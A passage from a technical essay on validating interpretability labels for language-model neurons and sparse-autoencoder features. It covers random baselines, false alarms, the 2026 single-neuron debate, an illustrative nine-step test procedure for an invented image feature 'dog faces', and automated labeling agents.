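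Earlier studies had found clearer differences. Anthropic's 2023 study reported that label scores separated trained one-layer networks from random ones, and a 2024 study found that SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues also saw a gap in their smallest models, but it narrowed as the models grew. They suggest that chess is a poor guide to language because important chess concepts, such as a knight fork, need not be as rare as many word meanings. These findings can all be true because the value of a random baseline depends on the model, the data and the score.

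Korznikov and colleagues randomized the SAE instead of the model. In one version, each decoder direction had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. In others, they froze the encoder or decoder. On activations from Gemma-2-2B, the restricted SAEs scored 0.87 for their labels and fully trained SAEs scored 0.90. When the features were used to edit knowledge stored in the model, the restricted SAEs scored 0.73 and the fully trained ones 0.72.

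In the version with partly frozen directions, features could still move a long way toward real features. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting direction can also have a cosine of 0.6 with a real feature at right angles to that start. By comparison, two random directions in a space of 2,304 dimensions, like Gemma's, typically have a cosine of only about 0.02. The fully frozen versions are therefore the cleaner test, and their label scores also stayed high.

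### False alarms and misses

If a label is too broad, the judging model predicts activation where there is none (a false alarm), and if it is too narrow, the model predicts no activation where there is some (a miss).

Paulo and Belrose tested each label on 100 passages that activated the feature and 100 that didn't, so their score counts both missed activations and false alarms. But using equal numbers understates the problem of false alarms when a feature is rarely active. Suppose a feature is active in one passage out of 1,000, and a judging model using the label correctly classifies 95% of active passages and 95% of inactive ones. In a million passages, the model would find 950 of the 1,000 active ones but raise 49,950 false alarms. Fewer than 2% of its positive predictions would be right, even though the label would score 95% on the balanced test.

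Inactive passages chosen at random are easy to reject because most have nothing to do with the label. If the label is "questions about songs", a harder test would include questions about films and statements about songs. If the feature responds to any question about popular culture, the label would fail on the questions about films, an error that random passages would almost never reveal.

Misses are easiest to overlook when the active test passages come from the top of the activation range. The "for example" explanation of the Pythia neuron would score well on such a test, but much worse if the passages included activations below 5. Zimmermann's group found the same problem in vision networks, where people could predict extreme activations but not more moderate ones.

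Tigges and colleagues' descriptions predicted with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire in a passage, compared with random text. They also removed a neuron's activations, which made the model worse at predicting text, and replaced them with values that a judging model had simulated from the description. For strong activations, this repaired 73% of the repairable damage. False alarms and misses both reduce this score, but errors that hardly affect the model reduce it only slightly.

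### Single neurons in 2026

Several groups now argue that researchers gave up on individual neurons too early. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of features as SAE features are. This would remove one reason for training an SAE. Neurons also don't depend on the SAE's random seed.

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire estimated that about 90% of neuron poles in Qwen3-32B have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, which can be positive or negative in a modern language model. The neuron adds its activation times a fixed list of numbers to the residual stream, the running total that all layers read from and add to, so a negative activation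 adds the opposite of what a positive one adds. A suppressed neuron in the visual cortex, by comparison, only fires less.

Separating a neuron's positive and negative poles is sensible, because a list of top passages that ignores the sign of the activation could mix two kinds of text. It also changes which neurons count as polysemantic. A neuron that responds to legal terms when positive and to recipes when negative would once have counted as polysemantic, but it is now treated as two poles that each respond to one kind of text.

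The 90% figure is far higher than the one from 2023, when an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the models, tools and definitions have all changed since then. Cammarata describes the estimate as preliminary and says it depends on what counts as one thing and on how weak an activation one considers. For example, a neuron for the *Titanic* also activates weakly on stories of other voyages and steam engines. Cammarata treats these as extensions of the neuron's main function, while a stricter reader might count them as cases that the label "Titanic" doesn't fit.

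Tigges and colleagues, also at Goodfire, provide evidence that weak activations matter less than strong ones. When they switched off the weakest 92.2% of activations in the part of the model they studied, the model's loss, a measure of its errors in predicting text, rose by only 2.9%. Strong activations therefore contribute most to the model's predictions, which is a better reason to study them than convenience.

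In a reply titled *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a group posting as inneratom-ai (2026) allowed the same 2.9% rise in loss in 23 open models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but more neurons overall. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number needed for each token rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. The group also pointed out that Goodfire had left one always-active component of its model untouched. With that component counted, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons instead of 7.8%.

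The reply shows that explaining a large model's response to one token may involve very many neurons. It doesn't test whether each neuron has a single function, which the group plans to test in a separate labeling study. For now, the 90% figure is based on Goodfire's own audits.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied both what activates neurons and what neurons add to the model's output. They read these contributions with the J-lens, which is based on a technique for finding the concepts a model is ready to put into words. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues introduced that technique in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

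One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was active for a question about password-cracking software and another about the author of the fourth Gospel. The output shows how these inputs are related. In both cases the neuron made the token "John" more likely, and the software is called John the Ripper. An automatic label based on the neuron's activations didn't mention John.

This suggests another reason a neuron's label might change with the corpus. A neuron may respond to songs in one corpus and battles in another because both call for the same output. But this explanation may not apply to Bolukbasi's neuron 221, which was a position in BERT's final summary of a sentence, not an MLP neuron with its own output. The 1% figure concerns concepts contributed at the same time, so it doesn't mean that the other 99% of neurons have a single meaning in every context.

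In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap tested whether interpretations of neurons can help detect harmful text. They chose neurons by looking at the passages that activated each one most, along with its label and outputs, then used those neurons as detectors. The neurons generally did better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labeled examples. A label can help someone find a useful detector even if it doesn't account for everything that activates the neuron.

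### How features differ from recording sites

Anthropic's *decomposing language models into understandable components* compares studying language models with neuroscience and notes that AI researchers can record every neuron at once, silence or stimulate any of them, and test any input. The table adds SAE features to the comparison.

| | Electrode site | Neuron in a language model | SAE feature |
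|---|---|---|---|
| Exists before the analysis | Yes | Yes | No |
| Same input, same response | No, spike counts vary | Yes, apart from rounding | Yes, apart from rounding |
| Changes during testing | It may drift or adapt | No, if the weights are fixed | No, if the weights are fixed |
| Number of tests | A few thousand in a session | Limited by computing power | Limited by computing power |
| Direct intervention | Usually affects many cells at once | Can change one neuron alone | Can change one direction alone |

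The rounding can matter when researchers read a model's replies instead of its activations. The *Neuron Persona Library* pushed each of the 442,368 MLP neurons in Qwen3-8B up and then down while asking the model who it was. In 34,220 of the 884,736 replies, the model claimed to be someone or something other than an AI, such as a smallpox virus. Under strong pushes, about a third of replies changed when the same question ran in a different batch, because tiny numerical differences can change one token and every later token depends on it. Even so, 536 of 580 clear personas recurred in every batch tested.

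No experimenter could stimulate every neuron in a monkey's visual cortex one at a time, but these results still need careful interpretation. The interventions were 0.5 to 1.25 times as large as the typical total activation in the residual stream, so they were probably far outside the model's normal operation. Optogenetic stimulation in monkeys probably has the same problem.

The features a researcher finds depend on the SAE, even when each feature's activations can be measured exactly. A feature measured without noise on a billion passages may still be missing from an SAE trained with another seed. In a larger SAE, several narrower features might replace it, each with its own top passages and label.

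## A test procedure for one AI feature

Suppose an image model divides each picture into 256 patches, and a researcher has trained an SAE with 16,000 features on the patches' activations. The photographs that most strongly activate feature 4117 are close-ups of dogs, so an automatic labeler has named it "dog faces". The feature is invented, and all numbers below about it and its tests are illustrative. Nine steps, most of them adapted from monkey experiments, would test the label.

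| Step | Neural study behind it | Error it catches |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Fix the activation score and a natural-image baseline | Rose and colleagues' repeated fixed images | Calling a picture special when ordinary photographs do as well |
| 2. Re-make the top photographs in each generator | Bardon and colleagues' stylized faces | Blaming the feature for what a generator can't draw |
| 3. Run ten searches in each of two generators | Wang and Ponce's paired evolutions | Mistaking an accident of one run, or a generator's habit, for a preference |
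| 4. Score the winners again | Ponce and colleagues' retest of unit Ri-10 | Trusting a score that came from luck or a model's error |
| 5. Compare with pictures made for other features | Bardon and colleagues' nonface neurons | Mistaking a shared style for a shared preference |
| 6. Vary the winners in several directions | Wang and Ponce's tuning slices | Assuming that everything in the picture matters |
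| 7. Inspect the lower tail | Karantzas and colleagues' least activating images | Describing only the peak |
| 8. Look for counterexamples of both kinds | Bardon and colleagues' effective pictures without faces | Keeping a label that is too broad or too narrow |
| 9. Change the feature and measure the output | Shahbazi and colleagues' stimulation of IT | Assuming that a feature's inputs reveal its effects |

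### The score and the baseline

The SAE produces an activation for every patch, so the researcher first has to turn 256 numbers into one score. *AnyBottle* (Stammer, Rao and colleagues, 2026) builds small, readable classifiers from SAE features and uses each feature's largest activation in the image. The average could rank pictures quite differently. A picture with one patch at 12 and the rest at zero has a maximum of 12 but an average of about 0.05, while a picture with every patch at 1 scores 1 on both. A search that maximized the average would probably cover the picture with copies of one pattern. The maximum suits a "dog faces" feature better, because one face should be enough for a high score.

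An SAE feature's activation is exactly zero for most pictures, so a search cannot use it to rank them. Until the feature becomes active, the search can instead maximize the value that the encoder calculates before replacing negative results with zero. The researcher can still report the activation itself.

The baseline is a million photographs that were not used to train the SAE or the generators. The researcher uses half of them to develop labels and the other half to test them. Feature 4117 is active in 4% of the photographs, exceeds 5 in 1%, and peaks at 14. The researcher defines a strong response as anything above 5 and keeps that threshold for all later steps.

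### Twenty searches

DeePSim and BigGAN make a useful pair because DeePSim tends to draw textures and BigGAN objects. Wang and Ponce recommend extending such comparisons to diffusion models, and choosing generators partly by how smoothly a picture changes with its code. *DEXTER* (2025) offers one way to use a diffusion model with artificial networks, which is to adjust its text prompt to maximize a chosen unit's activation, though this limits the search to pictures that a prompt can produce.

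Before searching, the researcher recreates the top 20 photographs with each generator. The feature's average activation is 11 for the originals, 8 for the DeePSim copies and 7 for the BigGAN copies, so both generators can produce images that activate it strongly. Copies of random photographs score about zero.

The copies also set a minimum score that each search should reach. If the best BigGAN copy scores 9 and a BigGAN search ends at 4, the search has failed, because BigGAN can generate an image that scores 9.

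The researcher then runs ten searches in each generator from different starting codes, with 3,000 pictures per search, and keeps the final picture from each search. The DeePSim pictures score 15 to 22 and show pale, furry patches with dark spots. The BigGAN pictures score 10 to 16. Six show dogs' faces, two show seal pups and two show pandas.

A winning picture's score might depend on an exact arrangement of pixels, so the researcher makes 50 new variations of each winner by shifting, resizing or recompressing it slightly. Showing the same picture again would only repeat the score, because an artificial feature has no noise. For most winners, the average score across the variations is about a tenth below the original, but for one DeePSim picture it falls from 22 to 4. Under a rule set in advance, the researcher replaces that picture with the result of an eleventh search and reports the replacement.

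An independent model is necessary only if the search used predicted activations, for example from a language model given captions of the images. Training a second SAE with another random seed is a separate test of whether the feature recurs.

### Comparing the pictures

Ten pictures from one generator form 45 pairs, and ten from each of two generators form 100 cross-generator pairs:

$$\frac{10 \times 9}{2} = 45 \qquad 10 \times 10 = 100$$

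The researcher crops each picture around its most active patch so a small shared feature isn't lost in the background. A network unrelated to the image model then measures how similar the crops are.

The researcher runs the same 20 searches for 40 other features to find out how similar crops are when they come from different features. Pairing each of feature 4117's ten DeePSim pictures with all ten BigGAN pictures from each of the 40 features gives 4,000 comparison pairs.

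| Pictures compared (illustrative values) | Pairs from feature 4117 | Average similarity | Average with other features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both from DeePSim | 45 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Both from BigGAN | 45 | 0.66 | 0.50 |
| One from each | 100 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

The similarity of 0.62 within DeePSim looks impressive until one sees that DeePSim pictures made for different features reach 0.54. The cross-generator row is the most informative, because the two generators share less of their style. If the comparison pairs have a standard deviation of 0.08, the effect size is

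$$d = \frac{0.50 - 0.40}{0.08} = 1.25$$

This is far larger than the 0.2 for Wang and Ponce's monkey sites, although they compared whole pictures.

As in Wang and Ponce's comparison, the pairs aren't independent. Treating all 4,000 as independent would give their average a standard error of $0.08/\sqrt{4{,}000} \approx 0.0013$. The averages for the 40 other features have a standard deviation of 0.04, so treating each feature as one observation gives a standard error of $0.04/\sqrt{40} \approx 0.0063$, five times as large.

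To calculate an interval for $d$, the researcher draws 40 of the comparison features at random, allowing repeats, and keeps all the pictures from each feature together. The researcher also redraws feature 4117's ten searches in each generator, because its 100 pairs come from only 20 pictures. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the values of $d$ run from 0.8 to 1.7.

The choice of comparison features also affects $d$. Ten of the 40 respond to other animals, and the average similarity with those ten is 0.46. Using only them for comparison reduces $d$ to 0.5, so much of the agreement between the generators would appear for any animal feature.

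### Around and below the peak

Wang and Ponce used a binary search to find how far a code must move to change the picture by a given amount. The researcher does the same here, moving in 20 directions from each winner and making eight new pictures per direction. Measuring each picture once is enough.

Activation should fall in most directions because the searches ended near a peak, so the researcher looks for the changes that reduce it most. Turning a dog into a seal lowers activation only from 14 to 12, while darkening the dog's fur lowers it to 2. Some directions change several things at once, so the researcher edits only the fur color to confirm that it caused the drop.

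The description should also include changes that have little effect on the feature's response. In one example from *Letting the neural code speak*, the description correctly named an eye-like shape, but the images generated from it didn't fully reflect that background color had little effect on the neuron's response.

The lower tail requires a different approach than it does for neurons. An SAE feature's activation can't fall below zero, and 960,000 of the million photographs are tied at zero, so any list of the "least activating" ones would be arbitrary.

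The researcher examines 100 photographs with scores between 0 and 2. Many show buttons or polka dots on pale cloth, which suggests that the feature responds weakly to dark spots even when there is no animal. The researcher also adds objects to pictures that strongly activate the feature to see what lowers the score. A collar doesn't change the score, but dark stripes around the eyes halve it.

### Counterexamples and interventions

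Two random samples of photographs test whether the label "dog face" fits the feature. People look at 200 photographs that activate the feature strongly and call 132 (66%) dog faces. They then collect 200 photographs of dog faces without looking at the activations, and 110 (55%) activate the feature strongly. Each percentage has a margin of error of about 7 points. The label is too narrow because the feature also responds strongly to other things, and too broad because many dog faces don't activate it strongly.

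A search can find more extreme counterexamples. To find strong activators that aren't dog faces, the researcher maximizes

$$s(x) - \lambda\,p_{\text{dog}}(x)$$

Here $s(x)$ is the feature's score, $p_{\text{dog}}(x)$ is a separate classifier's probability that the picture shows a dog's face, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily the search penalizes dogs. With both signs reversed, the search finds dog faces that leave the feature inactive. People have to check the results, because the search can exploit the classifier's mistakes. The original search finds snowmen and blueberry muffins that score 12, and the reversed search finds black Labradors that score zero.

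Checking real examples has shown a label to be too broad before. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) examined an attention head, a component that moves information between tokens, which earlier researchers had called a "previous-token head". The head attended most to the previous token in only 42% of 150 examples.

The researcher now proposes "dark, round spots on pale fur or a similar surface" and tests it on the unused half of the photographs. Of 200 photographs that strongly activate the feature, 93% fit the new description, and of 200 chosen to fit the description, 88% strongly activate the feature. Testing on the original half would have favored the new description, because the researcher based it on those photographs.

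Finally, the researcher changes the feature inside the model:

$$h' = h + (a' - a_j)\,d_j$$

Here $h$ is the list of activations at a patch, $a_j$ is the feature's current activation, $a'$ is its new value and $d_j$ is its direction. Setting $a'$ to zero removes the feature and leaves everything else at that patch unchanged. When adding the feature, the researcher keeps $a'$ below 14, the feature's highest activation on the photographs.

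Removing feature 4117 lowers the probability of the correct label by 6 percentage points for seals but only 1 point for dogs. Removing other, equally active features changes either probability by about half a point. The feature therefore matters more for recognizing seals than its original name suggests.

A feature's inputs can be a poor guide to its effects. In *From Input to Output*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 215 language-model features for which they had reliable descriptions of both inputs and effects. For 70.7% of them, the two descriptions didn't express the same concept. One feature responded to text about tourism and promoted the names of destinations, such as Malibu and Puglia. Another responded to "progress" and promoted British forms such as "whilst", and the researchers found no connection between the two.

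### What the results permit the researcher to say

The researcher should choose the criteria before seeing the results. In this example, a label must score at least 80% in both samples, and $d$ must be clearly above zero.

| Outcome | Results | Permitted wording |
|---|---|---|
| Label supported | "Dog faces" passes both samples, and the searches agree | "In the photographs and generators tested, feature 4117 responds strongly to most dog faces and rarely to anything else." |
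| Label narrowed to a visual motif | "Dog faces" fails, but a description of the shared pattern passes on new photographs | "Feature 4117 responds to dark, round spots on a pale surface, which many dog faces contain." |
| No single description | Successful searches end in unrelated pictures, and no proposed label passes both samples | "Several kinds of picture activate feature 4117, including dog faces and steering wheels. No single description accounted for them." |

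Feature 4117 falls in the middle row. None of the three wordings includes the phrase "the model's dog-face detector", which would be a claim about the feature's function. The intervention supports the separate sentence "Removing the feature makes the model less accurate on seals."

The last outcome doesn't prove that the feature is meaningless, because the right description may be hard to find from the available evidence. For example, *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes an SAE feature tested on photographs of birds. Its activation was 5 or 6 out of 10 on patches of grass, sky and leaves, but 3 on patches of feathers. The feature may respond to backgrounds, but a language model that labels it from captions of isolated patches has no information about where each patch was in the photograph.

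### Systems that automate parts of the procedure

Several AI agents already propose labels and test them. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas et al., 2025) introduced SAIA, which looks for the visual attributes that affect an image model's score. SAIA finds the highest-scoring images, generates and edits others, and writes a description. Another language model then writes prompts for images that should score high or low if the description is right. If the scores don't separate well enough, SAIA revises the description and tries again, for up to ten rounds. Its predecessor, MAIA, also runs experiments but lacks this final test.

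The researchers tested SAIA on models with known, built-in preferences. Five models required two attributes together, such as a wooden bench on a beach, and SAIA identified both attributes in four of them. In another five, either attribute was enough, and SAIA identified both in only one, while MAIA did not identify both in any model of either kind.

Li and colleagues think SAIA probably stops once it has found one attribute. The final test may not reveal the mistake, because if the description is "wooden benches", the pictures of other benches will seldom show a beach. An agent like this could therefore report a single label for a feature that belongs in the last row of the table.

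Han, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *SAGE*, reduce this risk for language-model features by starting with four explanations and testing each one separately. One feature's existing label was "English negative contractions using 'n't'". SAGE found that "won't" and "don't" didn't activate the feature, and narrowed the label to "can't".

Liu and colleagues' agent, DAFI, covers more of the procedure. It tests text that should activate a feature, near misses that shouldn't, and the effect of changing the feature. On 100 features, it scored 91.4% for describing inputs, compared with 78.3% for SAGE. However, DAFI recalculates the threshold for "active" for each new hypothesis, so successive labels are harder to compare than they would be with a fixed threshold.

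A description that has been revised repeatedly also needs a final test on new images. A useless description would correctly predict high or low scores for about 10 of 20 images by chance, but the best of ten useless descriptions would get about 13 right.

More autonomy doesn't guarantee better explanations. Haklay and colleagues built an agent that used an average of 14.2 tool calls to explain each component of a language model. Its explanations matched those of human experts about as well as a single-pass analysis did. The language model behind the agent had also memorized at least one of the published answers. To test whether the agent was using its evidence, the researchers gradually replaced the experimental results with shuffled ones. Accuracy fell substantially once more than 70% of the results were shuffled, so memory alone couldn't explain the agent's performance. The same control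 would work for feature 4117. If an agent still answers "dog faces" after the feature's activations are shuffled, its answer doesn't depend on them.

### What to drop when there are thousands of features

One pass through the baseline photographs measures every SAE feature, but each feature needs its own search, so searching takes far more compute per feature.

| Step (illustrative costs) | Model runs for one feature | Model runs for all 16,000 |
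|---|---|---|
| Natural-image baseline | 1 million, shared by all features | 1 million |
| Twenty searches | 60,000 | 960 million |
| Fresh variations of the winners | 1,000 | 16 million |
| Pictures in 20 directions | 3,200 | 51 million |
| Removing the feature from 400 photographs | 400 | 6.4 million |

The searches for the 40 comparison features add another 2.4 million runs, but the researcher can reuse those pictures.

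The researcher should cut the repeated searches first, along with steps 4 to 6, which need the pictures that win those searches. The researcher should keep the baseline, the weak activations and both samples of photographs, since the activations are already stored. A vision-language model can do most of the labeling while people check some of its answers. If the budget allows, the researcher should also keep a small intervention, because nothing else in the screen measures the feature's effects.

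Even automated labeling takes a lot of computation at this scale. DAFI used about 758,000 tokens per feature, so 16,000 features would take about 12 billion. Stammer and colleagues avoid most of this computation by first selecting the features a particular task needs, often a few dozen, and then using an agent such as MAIA to name only those. They still recommend that a person check the names.

Because the screen doesn't include searches, it will miss activators that don't appear in ordinary photographs, including some that an attacker might create. The researcher should therefore mark labels that pass as "tested on photographs only". To estimate how often these labels are wrong, the researcher can run the full procedure on a random 100 of them. If 12 fail, the estimated error rate is 12%, with a 95% interval of about 6% to 20%. Features that matter for a safety decision should get the full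 procedure even if they are not in the random sample.
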